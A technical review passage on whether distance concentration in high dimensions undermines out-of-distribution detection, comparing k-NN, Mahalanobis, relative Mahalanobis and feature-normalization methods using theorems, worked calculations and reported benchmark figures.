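Beyer and colleagues proved that distances lose contrast if their relative variance goes to zero, but not what happens if it doesn't. Durrant and Kabán (2009), in *When Is 'Nearest Neighbor' Meaningful: A Converse Theorem and Implications*, supplied the missing half. Suppose the sample is large enough for the mean of $D^p$ to lie between the smallest and largest sampled values. Then

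$$\frac{D_{\max}}{D_{\min}}\to 1 \text{ in probability}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{\operatorname{Var}(D^p)}{\big(\mathbb{E}[D^p]\big)^2}\to 0$$

So if the relative variance does not vanish, neither does the contrast.

The proof uses the fact that the mean lies between $D_{\min}^p$ and $D_{\max}^p$, so each $D_j^p$ divided by the mean lies between $D_{\min}^p/D_{\max}^p$ and $D_{\max}^p/D_{\min}^p$. Both bounds approach 1, so the normalised distance does too, and Durrant and Kabán conclude that its variance goes to zero. This last step needs another condition, because rare, very large values can keep a variance large. The k-NN detector uses unit-length vectors, which are never more than 2 apart, so they meet that condition as long as their average distance does not shrink to zero.

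### Coordinates that share hidden factors

Durrant and Kabán then looked for realistic data that keep their contrast. In their model, each coordinate is a weighted sum of $L$ hidden factors plus independent noise:

$$x_i=\sum_{l=1}^{L}a_{il}\,y_l+\varepsilon_i$$

The factors $y_l$ are common to all coordinates, and the weight $a_{il}$ determines how strongly coordinate $i$ responds to factor $l$. With a single factor, the relative variance of the squared length of $x$ approaches

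$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y^2)}{\Big(\mathbb{E}[y^2]+\dfrac{\sum_i\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_i^2]}{\sum_i a_i^2}\Big)^2}$$

The fraction in the denominator is the ratio of the total noise to the total contribution of the factor. If the number of coordinates that respond to the factor grows in proportion to $m$, the fraction stays bounded and contrast persists in any number of dimensions. If the number of pure-noise coordinates grows faster than the number that respond to the factor, the fraction grows without limit and contrast disappears.

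In one of their simulations, the factor and the noise are standard normal, and each coordinate has a weight of either 1 or 0 on the factor. The formula gives these limits, which also apply to squared distances between two points.

| Share of coordinates that respond | Relative variance | Relative spread of squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 71% |
| 50% | 0.22 | 47% |
| 10% | 0.017 | 13% |
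| 1% | 0.0002 | 1.4% |

Durrant and Kabán found that distances did not concentrate in data with up to 1,000 independent factors and 1,000 coordinates when the weights linking factors to coordinates were drawn at random between 0 and 3. This is a counterexample to some researchers' conjecture that contrast survives only if the data have few underlying dimensions. When Durrant and Kabán instead made the weight vectors of different factors orthogonal, the relative variance of the distances fell towards zero with as few as 25 factors. They conclude that contrast depends on how richly the coordinates correlate, not on the number of factors.

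The counterexample refutes the conjecture only if "underlying dimensions" means the number of factors. Because all the weights are positive, every factor pushes all the coordinates the same way. If the weights are uniform on that range, about three quarters of the total variance lies along a single direction. For Gaussian data, the relative variance of squared distances is $2/d$, where $d=(\sum_j\lambda_j)^2/\sum_j\lambda_j^2$ is an effective number of dimensions calculated from the variances $\lambda_j$ along the principal directions. Here $d$ is only about 1.8, despite the 1,000 factors. The example is therefore consistent with von Brünken and Zimek's view that intrinsic dimension explains concentration better than the number of attributes does.

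Durrant and Kabán also compared real datasets with thousands of dimensions. For each point, they compared the distance to its nearest neighbour with the distance needed to take in half of the other points. In a set of 25 tumour samples with 9,857 gene measurements each, which earlier researchers had found nearly impossible to classify, the second squared distance was at most 1.67 times the first for every sample. For brain tumours, with 5,597 measurements, the factor was 2.33. Distances were much more spread out in four text collections, even though one of them, a set of 1,740 conference papers, had 13,649 dimensions, more than any of the gene datasets. Durrant and Kabán suggest that most words in a text carry some information, whereas most genes are irrelevant to a given disease. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the three gene datasets had only 25 to 72 samples, and nearest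 neighbours tend to be closer in larger datasets.

### Clusters and the inputs between them

Beyer and colleagues had themselves named two exceptions to their pessimistic conclusion. One was data with few underlying dimensions. In their simulations, points on a two-dimensional plane kept the contrast of two-dimensional data even when written with 100 coordinates. The other was clustered data, provided that the query falls inside a cluster. The points in that cluster are then much closer to the query than the rest are, though it means little which of them is closest.

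Bennett, Fayyad and Geiger (1999), in *Density-Based Indexing for Approximate Nearest-Neighbor Queries*, proved a theorem for the second exception. They call two clusters pairwise stable if, as dimension grows, squared distances within a cluster converge to one value and squared distances between the clusters converge to a value $A$ times as large, with $A>1$. If a query's cluster is pairwise stable with every other cluster, the query's nearest neighbour almost certainly belongs to the same cluster once the dimension is high enough. Distances within each cluster still concentrate, but this helps because it keeps them distinct from the distances between clusters.

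For round Gaussian clusters of equal width $\sigma$ in $m$ dimensions, it suffices that the distance between centres grows as $\sigma\sqrt{m}$. Bennett and colleagues tested ten clusters spaced this way in 10 to 500 dimensions, and their search always found the two nearest neighbours by scanning one cluster. When they instead fixed the centres $2\sigma$ apart, the search had to scan more of the data as the dimension rose, because each new dimension added noise without adding separation.

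This exception seems to fit image classifiers, which are trained to form one cluster per class, but an OOD input need not fall inside any cluster. Beyer and colleagues warn that choosing the nearest cluster is then as meaningless as choosing the nearest point. That would be a serious failure for a search engine, but a detector only has to determine whether the input is farther from every cluster than ID inputs are from their own.

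### A simulated outlier with 100 coordinates

Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel tested the effect on outliers in a tutorial, *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data* (2012). They drew 100,000 points with up to 1,000 independent coordinates, either uniform or Gaussian. Distances concentrated, as expected, and so did the local outlier factor, a score that compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours and is close to 1 for ordinary points.

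They then added one outlier, placed two standard deviations from the mean in every Gaussian coordinate. About 5% of ordinary values lie at least that far out, so no single coordinate is enough to identify the point. Combining the coordinates made it stand out, and more clearly as the dimension grew. In a version with 10,000 points, Schubert (2013), in *Generalized and Efficient Outlier Detection for Spatial, Temporal, and High-Dimensional Data Mining*, found that at 1,000 dimensions the outlier was farther from every other point than any two ordinary points were from each other.

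In a second experiment, Zimek and colleagues fixed the dimension at 100 and varied the number of coordinates in which the outlier was unusual. In the other coordinates, it took random values like any ordinary point. When it was unusual in only a few coordinates, its outlier score did not stand out from those of ordinary points. The score rose as the number of relevant coordinates increased. They conclude that concentration "per se is not the main problem" and that what matters is the ratio of signal to noise.

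Durrant and Kabán call a coordinate relevant if it responds to a factor that other coordinates also respond to, whereas for OOD detection a coordinate is relevant if OOD inputs differ from ID inputs along it. A coordinate can meet either condition without the other.

### The signal-to-noise calculation

A short calculation for Gaussian data shows how the two quantities in Zimek and colleagues' second experiment interact. Suppose ID inputs have $m$ independent coordinates with standard deviation $\sigma$. The squared distance between two of them then has mean $2m\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sigma^2\sqrt{8m}$, as in the standard normal case but scaled by $\sigma^2$. Now let an OOD input have the same random variation plus a shift of $\delta$ in $q$ of the coordinates. This adds $q\delta^2$ to its mean squared distance from ID inputs. Measured in standard deviations, the gap is

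$$\frac{q\,\delta^2}{\sigma^2\sqrt{8m}}$$

With $\delta=2\sigma$ and 20 relevant coordinates out of 100, the gap is 2.8. If all 100 are relevant, the gap is 14. With 20 relevant coordinates out of 2,048, the length of ResNet-50's feature vectors, the gap is only 0.63 because the 1,948 additional coordinates contribute only noise.

In the best case for a subspace method, the 20 relevant coordinates are known in advance and the detector ignores the other 2,028. The formula then gives a gap of 6.3 instead of 0.63. Dropping coordinates at random, however, makes detection worse. Keeping a random quarter of them divides the signal by four but the noise by only two, which halves the gap.

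The first two views lead to different predictions about removing coordinates at random. If high dimension itself did the harm, removing them should help, whereas in this model it should hurt. Ghosal and colleagues' ablation with 85 random features per class had a mixed result, but it is an imperfect test of this because the masks applied only during training.

### Unstable neighbours and overlapping distances

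The dispute depends on the difference between unstable neighbours, which are a problem for a search engine, and overlap between ID and OOD distances. Only this overlap raises a detector's false-positive rate.

In the Gaussian example, the two problems come from different parts of the variance. The squared distance between two ID inputs has variance $8m\sigma^4$. Of this, $6m\sigma^4$ is variation among the distances from one input to different training points, which a search engine uses to rank them. The other $2m\sigma^4$ arises because some inputs lie farther from the centre of the data than others. With a large training set, the k-NN distance removes most of the first kind of variation, because it takes the same low rank from every input's list of distances. The relevant gap for k-NN detection is therefore about twice as large as the formula gives.

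The next table uses $\delta=2\sigma$ throughout. The last column is the approximate FPR95 of k-NN distance, with ID as the positive class.

| Coordinates | Relevant | Gap from the formula | Increase in mean squared distance | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 14 | 200% | about 0% |
| 100 | 20 | 2.8 | 40% | below 1% |
| 2,048 | 20 | 0.63 | 2% | about 65% |
| 2,048 | 91 | 2.8 | 9% | below 1% |

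In the last row, only 4% of the coordinates are relevant and OOD inputs are barely farther away than ID inputs, yet the detector makes almost no errors. The relative increase in squared distance depends on $q/m$, but the gap depends on $q/\sqrt{m}$. In this simple model, if the number of relevant coordinates grows faster than $\sqrt{m}$ but more slowly than $m$, all distances become nearly equal relative to their size. Detection still becomes nearly perfect, because the relative difference between the groups shrinks more slowly than the relative random variation.

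The figures illustrate the mechanism but do not predict results for a real network, whose features are neither independent nor Gaussian. The k-NN detector of Sun and colleagues also divides each vector by its length, which would change the figures.

High contrast does not guarantee good detection either. Suppose 100 coordinates all respond to one standard normal factor, as in the first row of the earlier table on shared factors, and each also has standard normal noise. Contrast is high, but an OOD input shifted by 2 in every coordinate looks like an ordinary input whose factor is 2 units higher. A detector that flags unusually high or low values of the factor would accept about half of these inputs at the 95% level. Without the shared factor, the same shift would be easy to detect. The correlations that preserve contrast in Durrant and Kabán's model can therefore hide an OOD input that deviates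 in the direction in which ID inputs already vary.

Contrast can even come from a source unrelated to how similar the vectors are. Lakshman and colleagues studied filtered searches, such as a shop's search limited to items with free shipping, where the system adds a penalty to the distance of every item that fails the filter. They proved that a large enough penalty adds enough contrast to make the search stable, even if the search on the vectors alone is not.

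A search can still succeed when contrast is low. *The Curse Revisited* (Vandaele and colleagues, 2022) derived conditions under which the neighbours found in noisy data are still likely to be the true ones, even though the distances concentrate. It also identified a "phase shift" beyond which neighbours become random.

Zimek and colleagues concede that concentration causes one practical problem, which is that scores may rank outliers correctly and still be so similar that nobody can tell where to put the threshold. *CFOF* (Angiulli, 2019) addressed this with an outlier score that provably does not concentrate in Euclidean space, however high the dimension. The problem is smaller in OOD detection because known ID inputs determine the threshold, whereas an analyst looking for outliers in an unlabelled database has no such inputs.

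### Detection that relies on concentration

Recent statistical work goes further and uses concentration to find outliers. Although *DOD* starts from the premise that classical distances degrade in high dimensions, its own method is also built on distances. It compares each point's whole list of distances with the lists of the others:

1. Compute the distance $D_{ik}$ between every pair of points.
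2. For each pair $i$ and $j$, measure how much their distances to all other points differ, $\Delta_{ij}=\sqrt{\sum_{k\neq i,j}(D_{ik}-D_{jk})^2}$.
3. Score point $i$ by how far its row of $\Delta$ lies from the column-by-column median of all rows.

In high dimensions, two ordinary points have nearly the same distances to everything else, so their rows of distances almost coincide, while an outlier's row differs. The accompanying theorem shows that the lowest outlier score exceeds the highest ordinary score with probability approaching 1 as the dimension grows. The outliers must either differ from ordinary points in average variance or have a squared shift whose average over all coordinates does not vanish. The second condition means, in effect, that the number of relevant coordinates must grow in proportion to the dimension. The theorem also assumes limited dependence between coordinates,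 since distances concentrate only if the noise averages out.

*DOD* was tested in simulations with 30 points in 500 dimensions, including three outliers shifted by one of two amounts. With the smaller shift, the outliers also had only a quarter of the ordinary points' variance, so they were closer to the ordinary points (typically about 25 away) than the ordinary points were to one another (about 32). A detector that flags only large distances would have missed all three. When the coordinates were independent, the version of *DOD* that separates the scores by clustering found all three outliers in every one of 1,000 runs, with essentially no false alarms.

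Correlation between neighbouring coordinates made the task harder. With a larger shift and half the ordinary variance, the same version found all the outliers when coordinates were independent. When each coordinate was a weighted sum of 22 consecutive noise terms, it found 63% of them and raised at least one false alarm in a third of the runs. This fits the signal-to-noise account, because correlated noise averages out more slowly. *DOD* was also applied to gene measurements and photographs of faces, but not to the features of a trained classifier. Its success therefore shows that outliers can be detected in high dimensions, but not how network features behave.

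### Nobody knows the relevant coordinates in advance

A defender of the first view can accept all of this and reply that it offers little practical help, because the relevant coordinates depend on the OOD input, which is unknown when engineers build the detector. An unfamiliar animal might differ from the training images in its fur features, and a damaged road sign in its shape features. Zimek and colleagues acknowledge that different attributes may be relevant for different outliers, and that a single reduction of the whole dataset, for instance by PCA, is likely to fail in such cases.

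Searching for the right subspace separately for each input creates new problems. A set of 342 coordinates has $2^{342}-1$ non-empty subsets, or about $10^{103}$, which is too many to search exhaustively. Distances in subspaces of different sizes are not directly comparable, since a sum over more coordinates tends to be larger. A method that compares each input with its neighbours also needs a subspace in which to find them, but the choice of subspace may itself depend on the neighbours.

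Among so many candidate subspaces, at least one will make almost any input look unusual. A Gaussian value lies within three standard deviations of its mean 99.73% of the time. With 1,000 independent coordinates, only about 7% of ordinary points stay within that range in every coordinate, so a detector that rejected any point with one extreme coordinate would reject the other 93%. Zimek and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a few candidate subspaces without looking at the test input.

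SNN is partly consistent with this advice, because its training fixes the features before the detector receives any test input. But it selects features for their relevance to the known classes, and whether unfamiliar inputs also deviate in those features is an empirical question. If SNN's training suppresses only variation that is irrelevant to both classification and OOD detection, $m$ in the signal-to-noise formula effectively falls while $q$ stays the same, and detection improves. If it also suppresses coordinates that would have revealed an OOD input, $q$ falls too, and the lower dimension may not compensate.

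## The view that feature length and covariance estimates do the harm

Distances can also fail because some feature vectors are much longer than others, or because Mahalanobis distance divides by poorly estimated variances. An engineer can correct both problems on a trained network without removing any features, so on this view high dimension is not the real obstacle.

### How length can reverse the order of distances

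Sun and colleagues found the problem with feature length in 2022, while developing the k-NN detector. They ran it on ImageNet with 2,048 features per image, with and without scaling the vectors to length one. Scaling lowered average FPR95 by 61.05 percentage points, to 38.47%. Without scaling, the detector must have accepted about 99.5% of OOD images, which is worse than chance.

They trace this to the lengths of the vectors, which tended to be greater for ID images than for OOD ones. Two long vectors can be far apart even if they point in nearly the same direction, as in this example:

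| Pair of vectors | Lengths | Angle | Distance | Distance after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID test image and a training image | 10 and 10 | 20° | 3.47 | 0.35 |
| OOD image and a training image | 2 and 3 | 40° | 1.95 | 0.68 |

Before scaling, the OOD image looks more familiar than the ID image. After scaling, only the angle matters, and the order reverses. This reversal does not depend on high dimensionality, since it also happens with two-dimensional vectors.

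The reversal requires some short training vectors. If the training vector in the second row had length 10, the OOD vector would be 8.56 away from it and the detector would correctly flag it. The problem is therefore that lengths vary widely within the training data, not simply that ID vectors are long.

### k-NN and Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet

k-NN outperformed Mahalanobis distance by about nine points on CIFAR-10 and by 33 on ImageNet, where Sun and colleagues used a ResNet-50. They tested both distances after ordinary training and after supervised contrastive training. The Mahalanobis figures for the contrastive network come from the SSD+ method.

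| OOD dataset | k-NN | Mahalanobis | k-NN, contrastive | Mahalanobis, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 59.77% | 97.00% | 30.18% | 57.16% |
| SUN | 68.88% | 98.50% | 48.99% | 78.23% |
| Places | 78.15% | 98.40% | 59.15% | 81.19% |
| Textures | 10.90% | 55.80% | 15.55% | 36.37% |
| Average | 54.68% | 87.43% | 38.47% | 63.24% |

They blame the Gaussian assumption, which they consider less plausible for a dataset with so many classes. But the comparison after ordinary training doesn't isolate the effect of that assumption, because their k-NN detector also scales the vectors to length one and the standard Mahalanobis detector does not.

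Contrastive training lowered k-NN's average by 16 points while the network kept all 2,048 features. This improvement was about as large as SNN's on CIFAR-100. A lower intrinsic dimension could partly explain it, as in the later comparisons with SNN.

Contrastive training adds a small network, the projection head, that compresses the 2,048 features to 128 numbers, and applies the training loss to those numbers. Sun and colleagues also ran k-NN on both versions, and the 2,048 features gave better results on every OOD dataset. They suggest that the longer vectors preserve more information. This result counts against the view that high dimension itself weakens distances, but it is not decisive, because the head removes particular information as well as dimensions. It learns to discard whatever does not help to match images of the same class.

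### A theorem about optimal decisions

Sun and colleagues also gave k-NN a theoretical justification. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs is OOD, and the best possible detector accepts an input if its probability of being ID is at least $\beta$. This is called a Bayes rule. To apply it, one needs to know where OOD inputs fall, and the theorem assumes that they are equally likely to fall anywhere the ID density is below some level:

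$$p_{\text{out}}(z)=\begin{cases}c_0 & \text{if } p_{\text{in}}(z)<c_1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The ID density comes from the same kind of k-NN estimate that Ghosal and colleagues later used, adapted to the surface of a sphere, which has $m-1$ dimensions:

$$\hat p_{\text{in}}(z)=\frac{k}{c_b\,N\,r_k(z)^{m-1}}$$

where $c_b$ is a constant and $N$ is the number of training images. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of being ID reaches $\beta$ exactly when the estimated density reaches $\beta\varepsilon c_0/\big((1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon)\big)$. Solving for the distance gives the rule

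$$r_k(z)\;\le\;\left(\frac{(1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon)\,k}{\beta\,\varepsilon\,c_b\,N\,c_0}\right)^{1/(m-1)}$$

A threshold on the k-NN distance therefore makes the same decisions as the Bayes rule with estimated densities. It matches the true optimum only if the density estimate is accurate. Sun and colleagues bound the estimate's error using a result from Zhao and Lai, with $m-1$ in place of $m$. Their guarantee therefore weakens as dimension grows, which two of them later made a central point of the SNN paper.

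Detection seems to depend little on the accuracy of the density estimate. Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the training vectors and reduced $k$ from 1,000 to 10. This raises the sampling-noise term in the bound, $k^{-1/2}$, from 0.03 to 0.32, but average FPR95 increased only from 38.47% to 39.18%.

Sun and colleagues chose their assumption about OOD inputs to express ignorance about what a system will encounter, but it is hard to defend as a description of real OOD inputs. The final features of a ResNet-50 are never negative, so its feature vectors all lie in one of $2^{2048}$ equal parts of the sphere. The assumption places nearly all OOD inputs in the other parts, where the network never puts a feature vector. Near-OOD inputs also tend to lie close to particular ID classes. If OOD density varies, the Bayes rule depends on the ratio of ID to OOD density, and ID density alone is not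 enough.

### Covariance matrices from too few images

Unlike k-NN, Mahalanobis distance requires an estimate of the covariance matrix. For 2,048 features, this matrix contains about 2.1 million distinct variances and covariances. If there are fewer data points than features, the estimated matrix has zero variance in some directions and therefore has no inverse. Software can substitute a pseudoinverse, but this gives those directions no weight, so the detector ignores any deviation along them.

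Having more points ($N$) than features ($m$) makes the estimated covariance matrix invertible but not necessarily accurate. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, then by the Marchenko–Pastur theorem the estimated variances along the matrix's principal directions range from about $(1-\sqrt{m/N})^2$ to $(1+\sqrt{m/N})^2$. Mahalanobis distance divides by these estimates, so it most overweights the directions whose variance is most underestimated.

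The next table gives the consequences for 2,000 Gaussian features. The last column shows the gap between ID and OOD inputs, measured in standard deviations, as a fraction of the gap that the true covariance matrix would give. This fraction is $\sqrt{1-m/N}$.

| Training points | Smallest estimated variance (true value 1) | Mean squared distance, new points relative to training points | Share of the gap that remains |
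|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 45% |
| 5,000 | 0.14 | 1.67 | 77% |
| 20,000 | 0.47 | 1.11 | 95% |
| 50,000 | 0.64 | 1.04 | 98% |
| 1,200,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 99.9% |

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) simulated such data in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*. With 5,000 training points in 2,000 dimensions, new points from the same distribution lay clearly farther from the fitted model than the training points did. The OOD points were shifted by a total of 8 standard deviations, but their distances overlapped too much with those of new ID points to separate the two groups. In another simulation, with only as many training points as dimensions, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell to about 50%. This fits the formula, which gives a remaining gap of zero. On the same data, the AUROC of the local outlier factor, which uses nearest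 neighbours instead of a covariance matrix, stayed above 80%.

The greater distance of new points is harmless by itself, because a detector takes its threshold from new ID inputs. The smaller gap does hurt detection, but with 5,000 points most of the gap remains. Even with the true covariance matrix, detection would not work well in the first simulation, because the shift adds only 64 to a squared distance with a standard deviation of 63. Most of the difficulty in that simulation comes from the large number of uninformative coordinates, as the second view would predict.

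### Four distances on network features

Maciejewski and colleagues then compared four distances to the nearest class mean on real features from a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 (2,048 features) and a DenseNet-169 trained on CIFAR-100 (1,664 features). They report the share of OOD images detected, which the table below converts to FPR95.

| ID and OOD data | Euclidean | Separate variances, no covariances | One shared covariance matrix | One matrix per class |
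|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 58% | 64% | 76% | 62% |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 45% | 86% | 46% | 59% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 85% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 88% | 63% | 71% | 81% |

Plain Euclidean distance had the lowest false-positive rate in three of the four tests, even though it does not use variances.

Sampling error does not explain these results well. Maciejewski and colleagues used a t-statistic to measure how much distances differed between training and test images. On CIFAR-10 it averaged 40.1 with a separate covariance matrix for each class but only 8.8 with a shared matrix, about the same as for Euclidean distance. Although sharing the matrix removed most of the discrepancy, the shared matrix had the highest false-positive rate on both near-OOD tests.

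The sampling argument is even weaker for ImageNet. A shared covariance matrix for 2,048 features is estimated from about 1.2 million images, so it would have almost no sampling error if the features were Gaussian. The 87.43% FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance in the 2022 comparison must have another cause, such as features that do not fit the Gaussian model.

### Shrinking, truncating and adjusting the matrix

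When data are scarce, a better estimate of the covariance matrix can greatly improve detection. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) showed this in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* for chatbots, which need to recognise requests outside their purpose. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on only five examples of each kind of request. They then kept its 768 features fixed and changed only the number of examples used to estimate the covariance matrix.

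| Examples used for the matrix | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 75.42% | 84.98% |
| About 30,000 | 4.92% | 98.92% |

This is the cleanest evidence that a poor covariance estimate can ruin detection, since the features were the same in both rows. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples, even though a covariance matrix estimated from 400 examples is singular with 768 features. The features therefore probably vary mainly in far fewer than 768 directions.

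A developer with only 60 examples cannot use this remedy, but can "shrink" the matrix by mixing it with one that has equal variance in every direction:

$$\hat\Sigma_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma+\alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{m}\,I$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)/m$ is the average variance and $I$ is the identity matrix. If the average variance is 1 and $\alpha=0.1$, a direction with an estimated variance of zero gets a variance of 0.1, so its weight is 10 instead of infinite. With this value of $\alpha$, Talur and colleagues raised AUROC from 85.13% to 94.39% in the same five-example setting. The Ledoit-Wolf method, which calculates $\alpha$ from the data, did almost as well, and so did ignoring all covariances between features. With 1,500 examples from another dataset, however, shrinkage made almost no difference (96.05% against 96.07%).

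Another option is to discard the directions with the smallest variances. *ReMaD* does this when it builds the inverse matrix, to avoid magnifying noise in those directions. But the discarded directions may be useful. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, tested this by computing the distance from part of the spectrum at a time. For some networks a few high-variance directions were enough, but one vision transformer did best with mainly the low-variance ones.

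Unusual training images can also distort the covariance matrix, even when the training set is large. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) therefore adjusts the matrix for each test input, changing it only outside the main directions of the training data.

### Subtracting a background distance

Relative Mahalanobis distance, from Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, deals with directions that say nothing about class. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training data without regard to class, and subtracts the distance to it:

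$$\text{RMD}_c(x)=\text{MD}_c(x)-\text{MD}_0(x)$$

Here $\text{MD}_c$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$, and $\text{MD}_0$ is the squared distance under the background Gaussian. The OOD score is the smallest value over all classes. In directions where all classes look alike, the class and background Gaussians nearly coincide, so their contributions cancel.

Ren and colleagues illustrate this with two classes in 1,024 dimensions. The classes differ only in the first coordinate, where their means are −1 and 1, and the OOD inputs have means of −3 and 3. Every coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.25. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 83.13%, although the OOD means were 8 standard deviations from the nearest class mean in the first coordinate. Relative distance reached 100%.

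The first figure can be explained without any error in the covariance estimate. The shift adds 64 to the squared distance, while the 1,024 coordinates contribute noise with a standard deviation of about 45. With the exact covariance matrix, a Gaussian approximation gives an AUROC of 83%. The example therefore supports the view that irrelevant dimensions do the harm at least as strongly as it supports the view that the covariance estimate does.

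The same pattern appeared in a real network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as OOD data. The OOD images were clearly farther away along the 120 directions with the largest variances, but not along the others, which made up much of the total distance. Relative distance raised AUROC from 74.98% to 81.08%. Using only the top 76 directions gave 79.72%, so a subspace of an ordinary network's features provided most of the gain without retraining. But Ren and colleagues chose 76 by trying every possible value on the test data, which a deployed system could not do.

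Whether relative distance helps depends on the network. For a vision transformer that had not been fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, it raised AUROC on this test from 67.19% to 79.91%. After fine-tuning, it lowered AUROC slightly, from 94.42% to 93.09%. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative variation, leaving little for the background Gaussian to cancel.

### Scaling to length one before fitting the Gaussians

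In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein apply the feature normalization used in k-NN to the older Mahalanobis distance. They divide every feature vector by its length, then compute the class means and the shared covariance matrix as usual. The method has no settings to tune.

A SwinV2 transformer classified 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly and a ViT 84.5%, yet with Mahalanobis distance the SwinV2 had a much higher FPR95 on NINCO (58.2% versus 31.3%). If the features of a class were Gaussian with this many dimensions, their lengths would be nearly equal. This was roughly true of the ViT's features, but the SwinV2's varied far more in length, both within classes and between them.

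The classes of the SwinV2 also differed in spread. In a typical direction, the variance of a class differed from the shared variance by about 51%, compared with 22% for the ViT. Scaling to length one reduced the SwinV2's figure to 35% and left the ViT's unchanged. (These percentages are the square roots of the mean squared deviations that Müller and Hein report.)

They then changed the lengths of SwinV2's OOD feature vectors without changing their directions. The detector caught every OOD image when the lengths were doubled and accepted all of them when the lengths were halved. It would even have accepted a vector of zeros. This explains why Mahalanobis detectors can accept plain black images, which produce weak activations and therefore short vectors. On three networks, Mahalanobis distance failed 5, 10 and 14 of 17 tests with simple synthetic images, but with scaling it passed all 17 on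 each.

The main experiment covered 44 pretrained ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets. The table shows average FPR95 for four of the networks and for all 44.

| Network | k-NN | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 40.0% | 41.6% | 36.9% | 26.7% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive | 47.0% | 95.5% | 90.2% | 44.5% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 67.8% | 49.5% | 62.5% | 52.0% |
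| ViT-B/16 ("augreg" training) | 54.3% | 25.7% | 30.8% | 28.3% |
| Average of 44 networks | 48.9% | 42.5% | 41.8% | 34.9% |

Scaling helped 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions were ViTs trained with the same recipe. Their feature lengths already varied little, so the explanation accounts for them too. It does not obviously account for the third exception, the standard ResNet-50.

The clearest case is the contrastive ResNet-50, where Mahalanobis distance did no better than random scores on the original features but slightly better than k-NN once they were divided by their length. Nearly all of k-NN's lead on this network therefore came from this scaling rather than from avoiding Gaussian assumptions. The 2022 results are harder to explain this way because, according to Müller and Hein, SSD+ also scales its vectors. If Sun and colleagues kept that step, SSD+'s 25-point deficit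 against k-NN needs another explanation, perhaps the different OOD datasets.

The two studies also disagree about whether ID or OOD images have longer feature vectors. Müller and Hein found that natural OOD images, such as those in NINCO, often have longer vectors than ID images, while noise images tend to have shorter ones. Length therefore doesn't reliably show whether an image is ID, which is a good reason to remove it by normalizing the vectors.

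Removing differences in feature length completely may not always be best. Janiak and colleagues divide each feature vector by a power of its length, $z/\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}$, where $\beta=0$ changes nothing and $\beta=1$ gives every vector length one. With $\beta=0.5$, vectors of length 16 and 4 get lengths of 4 and 2. The best $\beta$ varied between networks, and choosing it using only in-distribution data typically gave better results than fixing it at 0 or 1.

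### Where covariance error is a dimensionality effect

Part of this evidence could also support the first view. The error in an estimated covariance matrix depends on the ratio of features to images, so adding features without adding images increases the error. This scarcity of data is one meaning of the curse of dimensionality, separate from the tendency of distances to become nearly equal.

The effect is clearest when each class has its own covariance matrix. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, showed that the covariance matrices of ImageNet classes in a vision transformer's features differ by more than sampling error, so a shared matrix is wrong in principle. But with 1,000 classes and 768 features, separate matrices require estimating about 295 million numbers, compared with 295,000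 for a shared one.

Linderman and colleagues estimated a covariance matrix for each class but pulled it towards the shared one. On CIFAR-10, this raised near-OOD AUROC from 89.83% to 90.63%. On ImageNet, it reached only 70.66%, compared with 79.28% for a shared matrix. When they reduced the features by PCA, detection with the class matrices stopped improving at about 128 dimensions. A model with separate variances but no covariances reached 80.60% with all the features. Estimating fewer parameters thus worked at least as well as removing dimensions.

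They also noticed that a class with above-average variance in one direction tends to have it in most others. Differences in vector length between classes would produce this pattern, since doubling every vector in a class quadruples its variance in all directions. Scaling the vectors to length one may therefore remove some of the apparent need for a separate covariance matrix for each class.

Feature length gives the first view no such support. In the networks that Müller and Hein repaired, lengths and distances varied much more than a high-dimensional Gaussian would allow, rather than becoming nearly equal, and the reasons had little to do with whether an image was familiar.

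## The view that directions the classifier ignores carry the signal

A classifier is trained only to tell its training classes apart. If every training image is a photograph, a feature that separates photographs from X-rays does not lower the loss, although it would show that an X-ray is out of distribution. On this view, detectors need such features, and a subspace chosen for classification may discard them.

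### Principal subspace, residual and null space

The features of training images often fill only a small part of the feature space. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* reports that the 512 final features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 varied in only 85 independent directions, and that 29 directions held 99.5% of the variance. An unfamiliar input can look normal along those 29 directions and still stand out along the others.

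PCA finds the $D$ directions in which the training features vary most, which together span the principal subspace. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $P$, any feature vector, measured from a fixed origin, splits into two parts at right angles:

$$h=PP^{\top}h+r,\qquad r=(I-PP^{\top})\,h$$

The part outside the principal subspace, $r$, is the residual.

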